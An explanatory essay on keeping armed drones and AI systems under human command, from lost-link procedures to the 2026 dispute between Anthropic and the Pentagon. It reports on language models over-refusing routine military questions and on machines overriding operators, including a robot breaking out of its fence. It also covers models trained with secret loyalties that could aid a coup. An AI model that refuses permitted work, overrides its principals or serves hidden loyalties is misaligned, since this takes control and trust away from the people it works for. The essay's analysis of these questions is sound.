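If the drone's display announces an attack and the missile leaves eight seconds later, the commander has an intervention window of eight seconds.

She needs 4 seconds to notice the announcement, 6 to decide and 2 to send the stop order:

4 + 6 + 2 = 12 seconds

An operator may have a screen, a stop button and the legal authority to press it, but she is not supervising the machine in practice if she is four seconds too slow to stop it.

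A better alarm might cut the time she takes to notice from 4 seconds to 1, bringing the total from 12 seconds to 9. An instant link alone would bring it to 10. Doing both would bring it to 7, leaving one second to spare if she is alert and watching only one drone. The other option is to lengthen the window by making the drone wait. "Making human authority enforceable" discusses proposals for such pauses.

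A slow link delays both the drone's announcement and the operator's reply. If the announcement takes three seconds to reach her screen, she has three seconds less to respond, and her reply then has to travel back over the same link. A test that measures only how fast she presses the button leaves out both delays.

The same arithmetic helps show whether a weapon is operator-supervised as defined in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Under that definition, the weapon's design must let operators intervene and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The definition sets no time limit. But if a wrong attack would do unacceptable damage, a weapon that leaves eight seconds to intervene doesn't meet the definition when its operator needs twelve, even if the operator has a stop button.

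Burak Oktenli, who writes about AI governance for the Modern War Institute, argues that if a system finishes an action before a human can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority. This seems too strong. A ship's captain who switches on a gun to shoot down incoming missiles has authorised it to fire, even though she can't review each shot. But her authority then comes from the decision to switch it on, and her presence at the screen shouldn't count as a second safeguard.

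### Recalling an order

The same sum applies when the commander wants to take back her own order. In the coastguard case, the missile leaves 90 seconds after she orders the attack. She again needs 12 seconds to notice the new report, decide and send the recall, so the report would have to reach her within 78 seconds even if the recall reached the drone immediately. The report arrives after 60 seconds, but the recall spends 25 seconds in the orchestrator's queue. It reaches the drone after 60 + 12 + 25 = 97 seconds, 7 seconds after the missile has left.

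Faster attacks make recall harder. If engineers cut the time from order to launch to 40 seconds, the report would come too late even with no queue. Recall also depends on the weapon. A bomber crew can turn back hours after take-off, but the United States cannot recall a nuclear missile in flight.

A recall can arrive before the order it cancels if it takes a quicker route. The drone may then receive "cancel order 17" when it has no order 17, discard the message as meaningless, and carry out order 17 when it arrives. Engineers prevent this by numbering orders and having the drone store cancellations.

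### The two generals problem

After sending a recall, the commander will want to know that the drone has received it. The drone can reply, but the reply may get lost too. This is a case of what computer scientists call the two generals problem. According to Finematics, the problem first appeared in a 1975 paper about two groups of gangsters.

*Two generals and time machines* gives a version of the two generals problem in which an enemy army separates two generals who can communicate only by message. They win if they attack together, but either one loses if he attacks alone. Both are loyal, unlike in the Byzantine generals problem, but the enemy may intercept any message. The first general writes, "Attack at dawn." He won't attack until he knows the message arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. The second general won't attack until he knows his confirmation arrived. The first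 general can confirm that it did, but then he doesn't know whether his own confirmation arrived.

No finite number of messages solves this. Suppose some plans always work, and consider the one that uses the fewest messages. Its last message may get lost. The sender can't tell, so he attacks either way. Since the plan always works, the other general must also attack even if he doesn't receive the message. The message therefore makes no difference, and dropping it would leave a working plan with fewer messages, which contradicts the assumption. The argument fails only for a plan with no messages, and under such a plan the second general would have to attack whether or not the first wanted him to.

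*Review common knowledge part 3* explains that coordination is possible in what computer scientists call a synchronous system. If every message were certain to arrive within ten seconds, then ten seconds after the first general sent his order, both would know that they agreed, but a jammer removes that certainty.

### What engineers do instead

Engineers usually accept a small chance of disagreement. The computer scientist Fabian Kuhn (2015) shows in a lecture that the problem becomes solvable if the generals accept that chance and can make random choices. Repeating messages also helps. If each copy of the recall has a 90 percent chance of arriving and the losses are independent, the chance that all ten copies fail is one in ten billion. However, a jammer that blocks the first copy will probably block the next nine too.

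Designers can also choose to risk the disagreement that would do less harm. If the boat and the drone must enter a harbour together, each can wait outside until it has a recent confirmation from the other. Sometimes one will wait for no reason, but this is normally better than going in alone. The wording of orders also matters. Repeating "Turn right 30 degrees" is dangerous because a boat that receives it twice will turn 60 degrees, whereas "Steer 090" has the same effect however often it arrives.

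The most common method is to agree in advance what a vehicle will do when messages stop. The controller sends a short "heartbeat" message at regular intervals, and a vehicle that receives none for a set time starts a planned routine. In a design from *DesCert* (2022), a project on certifying drone software, the limit is three seconds. The commander then has a good idea of what the drone will do after she loses contact.

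One direction of a link can fail while the other still works. An accident report from the Department of Defense describes an MQ-9A drone on its final approach to an airfield. Another MQ-9A, transmitting at high power on the ground, interfered with its signal, and the crew stopped receiving data from their aircraft. About a minute later, following emergency procedures, they cut their own signal to it, which caused it to fly its stored emergency mission.

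The crew's silence thus worked as an order to fly whatever mission the aircraft had in its memory. The crew had tried to send an updated emergency mission after taking over the flight. If an update like this doesn't arrive, the aircraft will generally fly the old mission, so a crew needs to confirm the stored version while the link still works. Before the landing, the pilot had also switched off a modem, which cut the aircraft's link to a different control station.

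### Return, loiter, continue or abort

Lost link is the state of an uncrewed system that has lost contact with its controller. A vehicle in this state has four basic options: return to base, loiter at a safe place, continue its mission, or abort by landing, ditching or destroying itself.

Actual procedures often combine several of these. The drone in DesCert flies to a chosen point and circles while it tries to hold a connection for five seconds. If it succeeds, it resumes the mission; otherwise it goes home. It also goes home after the third interruption, because by then the link is too unreliable. In Skydio's *Lost Link Procedures* (2024), a drone on an automated task continues until a timer runs out and then returns, while a drone under manual control hovers during the same period. The operator sets the timer and the return behaviour before the flight. The EFF, a digital rights group,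 has published a plan for the military's Shadow drone that sends it to a holding point that is also a place to ditch.

How soon an unmanned aircraft reacts to losing contact varies a good deal. In a NASA simulation of air traffic control, Fern and colleagues used three procedures that operators were following at the time. In one the aircraft turned back after a minute, in another it turned back after eight minutes, and in the third it kept to its programmed route. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* notes that such differences between makers and operators make it hard for controllers to predict where an aircraft will go. A commander with a mixed fleet has the same problem, because some of her vehicles may come home when jamming starts while others carry on.

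The best default depends on what the vehicle carries.

| Default | Cost for a surveillance drone | Cost for an armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The search stops, and the enemy may follow the drone home | A convoy may lose its protection, and a live weapon flies back over friendly forces |
| Loiter | It burns fuel and sees only one area | The same, and it is an easy target with explosives on board |
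| Continue | It may enter an area that the commander has since closed | It may attack because of information that is no longer true |
| Abort | The aircraft is lost, perhaps with its recordings | The enemy may recover the weapon |

Continuing is often the least harmful choice for the surveillance drone, because it can keep filming the strait and deliver the pictures when contact returns. If it turned back every time it lost the link, the enemy could end the search with a jammer instead of having to shoot it down. For the armed drone, continuing could have by far the worst result, because a mistaken attack can't be undone.

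Designers can set different defaults for different functions of the same vehicle. When an armed drone loses contact, it could continue searching but keep its weapons locked, which suits the order "do not engage without my word" well. But if the drone is the convoy's only defence, the enemy can then disarm it by jamming its link.

Jamming may also prevent the default response, because a drone that has lost satellite navigation along with its radio may not be able to find its way home. Under DesCert's separate plan for losing satellite navigation, the drone waits a few seconds, returns to the last waypoint using motion sensors that gradually lose accuracy, and lands there. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) bases the response on what still works. The aircraft hovers if an outside service is briefly unavailable, returns to base if communications fail permanently, and makes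 an emergency landing if it has also lost its position. If an emergency landing is unsafe, it stops its engines and opens a parachute.

### Choosing new targets without contact

American policy used to have a specific rule for armed drones that lose contact. The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles be designed not to select and attack new targets when communications were poor or lost. Under that rule, the drone in the strait could have finished an attack the commander had already ordered but could not have begun another.

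The 2023 text no longer contains this rule. A weapon designed to choose new targets when its link fails doesn't meet the current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, so it normally needs the senior approvals that apply to autonomous ones. The policy therefore allows a weapon to choose targets while out of contact if senior officials have approved it or an exemption applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the expected advantage of autonomous weapons is that they can operate where communications fail.

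The weapon must still break off or seek operator input when an engagement exceeds its limits. Without a link it can't get operator input, so it has to break off. But the directive's glossary adds that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so the Department doesn't treat inaction as always right.

Defensive weapons on uncrewed vehicles are the hardest case. Scharre (2023) explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the 2012 version of the directive exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if people were on site and could physically shut the weapon down. The 2023 version also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed boats. If jamming cuts the link to such a boat, nobody can supervise its weapon, and the directive has no specific rule on whether the weapon must then stop firing.

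The rewrite that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could settle this, since Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that it is supposed to keep autonomous weapons within the chain of command. Restoring the 2012 rule would do that, and arguably so would letting weapons act alone on authority that a commander gave them beforehand.

### Permissive action links

Nuclear planners faced the problem of lost contact decades before anyone built drone swarms. They wanted weapons that would always work when the proper authority ordered their use and never work otherwise. These aims conflict because almost anything that makes unauthorised use harder can also hinder authorised use.

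A permissive action link, or PAL, favours "never" because it is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, quotes a weapons designer who compared the difficulty of bypassing a PAL to that of removing someone's tonsils from the wrong end. According to Bellovin, PALs are meant to stop enemy countries, terrorists, American troops acting without orders or under pressure, and allies. The allies were the original reason, since the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe.

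A nuclear weapon with a permissive action link (PAL) stays locked unless its crew receives a code. If an attack kills everyone who has the codes, the crew cannot use the weapon, which gives officers a reason to weaken the locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the launch code for Minuteman missiles had for years been eight zeros. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) says that Blair confused PALs with "use control systems", and the Air Force has since denied that it used such a code. The story is therefore poor evidence about PALs, but the incentive to weaken locks is real, and a drone operator who expects jamming would have it too.

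A lock can also check some conditions without contact. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, describes PALs alongside sensors that can keep a weapon from arming unless they detect that it has been through something like a real launch. A drone's weapons could similarly stay locked outside a marked area, provided the drone could still determine its location.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", to let retaliation go ahead anyway. The Soviet military first tested the system in 1984.

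Much of what is publicly known about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped build it and spoke to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. According to Thompson's account, as summarised in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, officials first had to switch Perimeter on, which they would do only in a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to monitor for nuclear explosions. If it detected an attack, it tried to contact the political and military leaders. If it got no answer, the conditions for retaliation were met.

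By this account, Perimeter didn't then launch the missiles by itself. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which also relies on Thompson, describes one man in a hidden bunker who would receive the authority to launch. The journalist David Hoffman, in *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes a small crew of duty officers who would fire command rockets. These rockets would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles. Hoffman also reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. *Dead Hand System*, a page on the hobbyist wiki HFUnderground and a much weaker source, says the original design was fully automatic.

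The best-supported description is therefore of a partly automatic system with people at the last step. No outsider has been able to inspect it, and Russia may have changed it since. It is also unclear how much those people were supposed to decide. An officer ordered to launch whenever three lights come on is in the loop, but he adds little judgment unless he is also allowed to conclude that the lights are wrong.

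Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A leader with an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. The argument is serious because the alternative was to decide within minutes from a radar report. But it depends on the system distinguishing the death of the leaders from a broken telephone line, at a time when many lines would be breaking. Requiring signs of nuclear explosions as well as silence makes that mistake less likely, but a single explosion could produce both the signs and the silence.

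### Delegating authority in advance

Perimeter is an extreme case of advance delegation, in which a commander authorises an action before the circumstances for it arise. President Eisenhower did this with human subordinates in the late 1950s, when he gave some American commanders authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. The naval commander might do it on a much smaller scale: "If you lose contact and a vessel fires on the convoy, you may attack that vessel."

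The main argument for this is that the convoy stays protected during jamming. The enemy also has less reason to jam, since cutting off the commander no longer disarms her drone. And she can make the decision in the afternoon, with a lawyer and a chart, instead of in six seconds at night.

But she has to describe the circumstances beforehand, and the drone's software has to recognise them. The software might mistake a signal flare for gunfire, or attribute a shot to the wrong vessel. An enemy who learned the conditions could try to stage them. A human subordinate with a dead radio faces the same uncertainty, but he can notice that something doesn't fit, while a machine may check only the conditions on its list.

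Authority delegated in advance is also hard to withdraw. If a ceasefire begins at 03:00 while the drone is out of contact, the commander can't send it new orders. The authority she gave it for periods without contact stays in force until contact resumes, unless she set that authority to expire sooner.

### Giving orders an expiry time

An order with an expiry time solves this problem. If the permission to attack expires at 03:00, the drone loses it then without receiving a message. The commander can also be confident that the permission has ended, which no exchange of messages over a bad link could guarantee. Computer scientists use the same idea to share files between computers, and call the temporary permission a lease.

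A time limit works only if the clocks agree. An ordinary quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million drifts by less than two seconds a day, which hardly matters here. However, many drones take their time from navigation satellites, and an enemy who can fake those signals might set a drone's clock back so that it still reads earlier than 03:00 after that time has passed. A separate onboard clock that radio signals cannot set back would prevent this.

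Expiry can leave a force helpless, because an enemy need only jam the link until the permission runs out and then attack the convoy. A longer permission gives more protection against this but takes longer to lapse when the commander wants to withdraw it. If each permission lasts 30 minutes and she renews it every 10, the drone will have between 20 and 30 minutes left when the link fails. It can then defend the convoy through a 15-minute interruption, but in the ceasefire it might remain free to attack until 03:30. She would also have to approve 36 renewals in a six-hour night, and may start approving them out of habit.

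American policy already requires something similar. Scharre reads the 2023 directive as ruling out autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography, but it doesn't set a maximum duration, so a commander could comply with a permission that lasts all night.

Some parts of an order should outlast others. Permission to attack should expire, but the ban on attacking without permission and the 12-mile limit should stay in force. If the software gave the whole search order an end time of 06:00, a boat still out of contact at 06:01 would have no instruction to stay away from the coast on its way home.

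## Machines that refuse orders

The naval commander orders her drone to attack a vessel in the strait, and the drone does nothing. It refuses by design, because an engineer decided months earlier that it should not attack in these conditions. "When a machine's goal conflicts with its orders" covers systems that resist an order because obeying it would interfere with a goal they are pursuing.

### Interlocks

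The simplest refusals come from interlocks, which block an action unless some condition holds and can work without a computer. Fighter pilots in the First World War fired machine guns through their own propellers, and a mechanical linkage stopped the gun from firing whenever a blade was in the way. The pilot's pull on the trigger was a valid order, but the linkage blocked it for a few hundredths of a second. Some warships have cut-outs that stop a gun from firing into the ship's own superstructure.

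Nobody calls it insubordination when a fighter's synchronization gear stops the gun from firing into the propeller, because the condition is physical, the device can detect it reliably, and the pilot never wants to hit the propeller. Interlocks are harder to justify when the commander might have a good reason to break the rule. If a drone's software never lets it cross a 12-mile line, for example, its commander can't send it across to find a lifeboat.

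### Taking the controls from a pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter goes further than an interlock because it steers the aircraft. The US Air Force began fielding it in 2014, after long development with NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. It is for pilots who are about to hit the ground because they have passed out in a hard turn or become disoriented or fixated on a target.

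The computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to pull up now, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. The system takes the controls only when the path is about to cut into a safety margin above the ground. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. A pilot who is awake can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the stick.

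The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way, and to prevent collisions. It therefore waits until almost any alert pilot would already have pulled up, so pilots who fly low on purpose seldom trigger it.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System pulled it out of the dive at a little over 4,000 feet. Lockheed Martin has credited the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (some F-16s have two seats).

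The system doesn't meaningfully override an unconscious pilot, because he hasn't ordered the dive. A better example of an override is a pilot who steers into a hill while staring at a target. The system acts against his input, but he would certainly agree with it if he looked up.

### A faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose when the aircraft seemed to be pitching up too steeply. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one.

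On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. In response, MCAS, an automatic flight control system that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual, pushed the nose down. The captain used a switch to bring the nose back up, but five seconds after he released it, MCAS pushed the nose down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

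A second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. The crew cut the power to the tail motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand, and when they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Both systems can take control from a pilot, so that alone doesn't explain why one has saved lives and the other ended them.

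| | Ground-collision avoidance | MCAS in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The predicted path is about to meet the terrain | One sensor reports a steep angle |
| Result of a false alarm | An unwanted climb lasting a few seconds | A push towards the ground |
| Handback | When the aircraft is clear | Temporary, because it acts again after five seconds |
| How the pilot stops it | A switch on the stick | Two switches on the centre console, after working out the cause |
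| What pilots knew about it | They trained with it | Nothing, before the first crash |

False alarms matter most because every sensor eventually fails. The designers of the fighter system chose an action that is usually harmless even when it is unnecessary. Boeing fixed MCAS by making it compare both sensors, act only once for each event, and never push harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back. A drone's rule against firing needs similar protection from a single bad reading, and the commander has to know about the rule before it takes effect in a fight.

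### The ethical governor

Neither aircraft system deals with the law. In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed one that would, with US Army funding. He called it an ethical governor, after the device on a steam engine that cuts the steam when the engine runs too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and works roughly as follows:

1. The robot describes the proposed attack in logical statements, such as what the target is, where it is and what is nearby.
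2. The governor compares these statements with prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an order that positively requires an attack on this target. If there is none, the weapon stays locked.
4. It estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and aiming point, and weighs this against the military value of the target. If every option would do too much harm, it blocks the attack.
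5. Otherwise it releases the weapon with the least harmful option that will do the job.

Arkin and his colleagues tested a prototype of the governor in simulation. One scenario was based on a 2006 event in Afghanistan, when an American drone filmed Taliban fighters at a funeral and US forces held their fire because the men were in a cemetery. The governor also refused to fire. Arkin's design let a human operator override it, but only by explicitly accepting responsibility.

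The third step is the best part of the design because it makes inaction the default. If an orchestrator lost the naval commander's weapons rule, as in "How an intermediary can change an order", the drone would still need a positive order to attack.

The first step is the weakest, because the governor relies on the description it receives. If the camera software labels a fishing boat as a patrol vessel, the governor will correctly apply the law as if it were a patrol vessel. The fourth step also requires someone to assign a number to the target's military value. If an engineer does so in advance, it raises the same problem as the penalty of 8 that sent the boat south.

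### How a robot can reject a command

A commander who meets a refusal needs to know the reason, because she will respond differently to a drone that lacks fuel and a drone that doubts her authority. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, then at Tufts University, worked on this in a 2015 paper titled "Sorry, I Can't Do That". Their robot accepts a command only after a series of checks. Applied to the drone in the strait, they would be:

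1. **Knowledge:** does it know how to do this?
2. **Capacity:** can it physically do it, with its present fuel and equipment?
3. **Priority and timing:** can it do it now, given its other tasks?
4. **Role and obligation:** does this person have the authority to order it?
5. **Permissibility:** would doing it break a rule?

If a check fails, the robot explains which one. In one demonstration, a person told a small robot standing on a table to walk forward. It refused because there was nothing ahead to support it. The person promised to catch it, and it walked off the edge into his hands. In another, the robot refused to switch off its obstacle detection because the person lacked the authority to order that.

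The table demonstration would worry a weapons officer because the robot dropped its refusal when someone told it something it couldn't check. The commander could overcome a mistaken refusal in the same way, by telling the drone that the fishermen have left the area, but an impatient operator could tell it the same thing without looking.

### Intelligent disobedience

A guide dog refuses to step into the road when a car is coming, even if its handler tells it to go. Mirsky (2025) uses this as a model for machines in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*. Rejecting a command concerns whether to carry out one instruction, but intelligent disobedience, in Mirsky's sense, also involves considering the plan behind it. For example, a guide robot could safely take the next turn its handler asks for, but it may recognise that the route leads to a crossing she can't manage and suggest another route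 before turning.

Mirsky uses a five-step procedure that she developed with Peter Stone. The machine keeps a standing objective, such as the handler's safety. It works out what the handler wants at the moment, infers how the handler plans to get it, checks that plan against both objectives, and mediates if there is a conflict. It can mediate by asking a question, proposing an alternative or, if necessary, overriding the handler.

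In the strait, the boat might detect that its next three waypoints are safe but that the fourth would put it on a reef at low tide. An early warning would be far more useful than a refusal at the reef. However, the boat has to infer the commander's plan, and if it infers wrongly, it will warn her about a plan she doesn't have.

Mirsky also matches forms of disobedience to levels of autonomy, and the forms at higher levels go well beyond refusal. A warehouse robot, for example, might break through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. This creates a new situation that nobody has approved, whereas a guide dog that refuses to leave the kerb only keeps its handler where she was. For an armed drone, breaking out would be machine override. A military version of intelligent disobedience could sensibly include warnings and refusals but exclude escapes.

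### How often language models refuse

The systems above refuse orders under conditions that someone wrote down. A language model refuses mainly because its developers rewarded it during training for declining dangerous requests. Nobody has a complete list of what it will decline. Developers usually have civilian users in mind, so the model may refuse a question about explosives that is routine for an army engineer.

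In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. They counted a flat "no" as a refusal, and a vague reply or change of subject as a deflection. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8 to 98.2 percent.

| Model | Refused (%) | Deflected (%) | Answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
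| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 45.1 | 12.8 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3 | 1.2 | 38.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 98.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

The researchers asked the veterans for realistic and common questions that a model was likely to refuse, so these figures don't mean that GPT 5.2 would refuse 95 percent of a soldier's questions. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if civilian ones look unsuitable.

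Still, some of the results are hard to explain as sensible caution. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6 percent of the questions in its ordinary mode and 83.3 percent in its reasoning mode. EdgeRunner's 20B model, built from an OpenAI model and tuned on military material, refused 96.7 percent, almost as many as the original. A commander who buys a military product may therefore inherit a civilian model's refusals without knowing it.

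Models refused far less often on another benchmark. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and asks what the law requires. The highest refusal rate was 1.7 percent, or nine questions, and most models refused none. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3 percent of these questions, compared with 25.8 percent of the veterans' questions.

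The difference probably comes from the questions. Johns and colleagues removed violent content by hand, and choosing between three statements about the law is unlikely to look dangerous. Even so, they suspect that words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" set off a few of the remaining refusals. Quoting a single refusal rate for a model therefore makes little sense. Finding out how often an orchestrator will refuse requires testing it on the orders it will receive, and neither benchmark does this, because both consist of questions rather than orders.

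A refusal also doesn't show that the model has judged the matter well. In *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), models received requests to help get round rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or allowed a justified exception. They refused 75.4 percent of the time. In 57.5 percent of cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule but still declined to help. If military models behave like this, an orchestrator might recognise that a limit no longer makes sense and still refuse to depart from it.

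### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The question of who may refuse the US military reached the courts in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had supplied defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these facts.

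In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and told him that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. He set a deadline of 27 February.

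Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break. It agreed to let the Department use its models for all lawful purposes, and said the contract kept them from directing autonomous weapons where law or Department policy requires human control. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a message to his staff. His criticism is strongest if the Department can loosen the limit by rewriting its policy, as Trump ordered it to do in June. OpenAI has said that the contract refers to the policies as they stood at signing. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise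 genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal on 31 August.

Two courts then reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California set aside one designation, holding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. She pointed out that a day after the Department formally called the company a risk, on 4 March, an under secretary emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". She also wrote that the Department is free to choose its suppliers.

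On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority read the underlying law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever the motive. It found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about sabotage and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

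The exclusion therefore stands for now. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that even before the September ruling, officials were preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case.

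### A model's refusal and a supplier's contract

A supplier can set limits in three places, and a commander would experience each differently. Much of the public argument treated Anthropic's contract as if it were a restriction built into Claude.

| Where the limit is | What happens when an order crosses it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The model declines or gives a vague answer | Whoever trains the next version |
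| A filter around the model | The request or reply disappears | Whoever runs the system |
| The contract | Nothing, at that moment | The two parties, or a court |

The contract included Anthropic's two prohibitions, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model that the military had already deployed.

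In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The Department of War had its own version, Claude Gov, whose monitoring software could record a risk score but couldn't intervene. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) found that the Department wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

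The appeals court had a reasonable answer to the point about deployed models. The military will want the next version of Claude, because, as the majority wrote, the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic shapes each new version through training, so a supplier's views could move from the contract into the model. But this is true of every supplier, and the Department tests each new version before approving it. Testing should catch common refusals, though it can easily miss one that appears only in an unusual situation.

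A contract that requires someone's permission can also have the same effect as a refusal, for example if a commander has only eight seconds to act and must first call for approval. Under Secretary Emil Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

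### The duty to disobey

Soldiers must obey lawful orders and may normally presume that an order is lawful. This presumption does not apply when an order is manifestly unlawful, meaning that a person of ordinary sense would recognise it as criminal. A soldier who carries out such an order can go to prison, whether or not the commander who gave it is punished.

My Lai is the standard American example of the problem of obeying illegal orders. On 16 March 1968, US soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley entered a Vietnamese village expecting enemy troops and found civilians, mostly old men, women and children. They killed between 175 and 500 people, according to Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*. Calley argued at his court martial that he had been following orders, but the jury convicted him of murdering at least 22 people. An appeals court later held that even a soldier of very limited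 understanding would have known that an order to kill unresisting civilians was illegal.

Some of Calley's men refused to fire. Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, who was circling above in a helicopter, landed several times to help the villagers and argued with Calley. He told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on him or on the people he was rescuing.

A drone can't commit a crime, so it has no legal duty to disobey criminal orders. But if an army replaces soldiers who might refuse with drones that never do, it loses a check on such orders without anyone having voted to remove it.

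In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when their users order them to. Otherwise, they warn, agents could become "AI henchmen", loyal to a person and indifferent to the law. They think the case is particularly strong for agents that work for governments, because many limits on government power depend on officials refusing illegal orders.

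### Obedient machines and coups

Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and civil servants can stay at home. In August 1991, Soviet commanders who were supposed to storm the Russian parliament building held back, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that machines that obey a single leader would make such cooperation unnecessary. It also warns of secret loyalties, where a developer trains a system to serve someone other than its apparent owner.

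Suppose a plot needs 20 units, and each unit's commander has a 30 percent chance of refusing. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If a single model controls all 20 units and has the same 30 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.7. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent and the first figure is too low. But copies of one model will tend to decide alike, and a plotter can test a model in private beforehand, which he can't do with a human commander.

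This argument depends on armies replacing a large part of their forces with drones, but not on drones being cleverer or crueller than soldiers. A navy with twelve drones and ten thousand sailors isn't much easier to turn against its country than one with no drones.

### Misjudging law and facts

The most practical objection to letting machines refuse orders is that they will refuse lawful ones by mistake. The best models averaged 95.4 percent in the test by Johns and colleagues, getting about one question in twenty wrong even with the correct answer in front of them. The models were weakest where they had to weigh competing values. Newer and larger models may do better, but the test questions stated the facts, which a drone at night would have to work out for itself.

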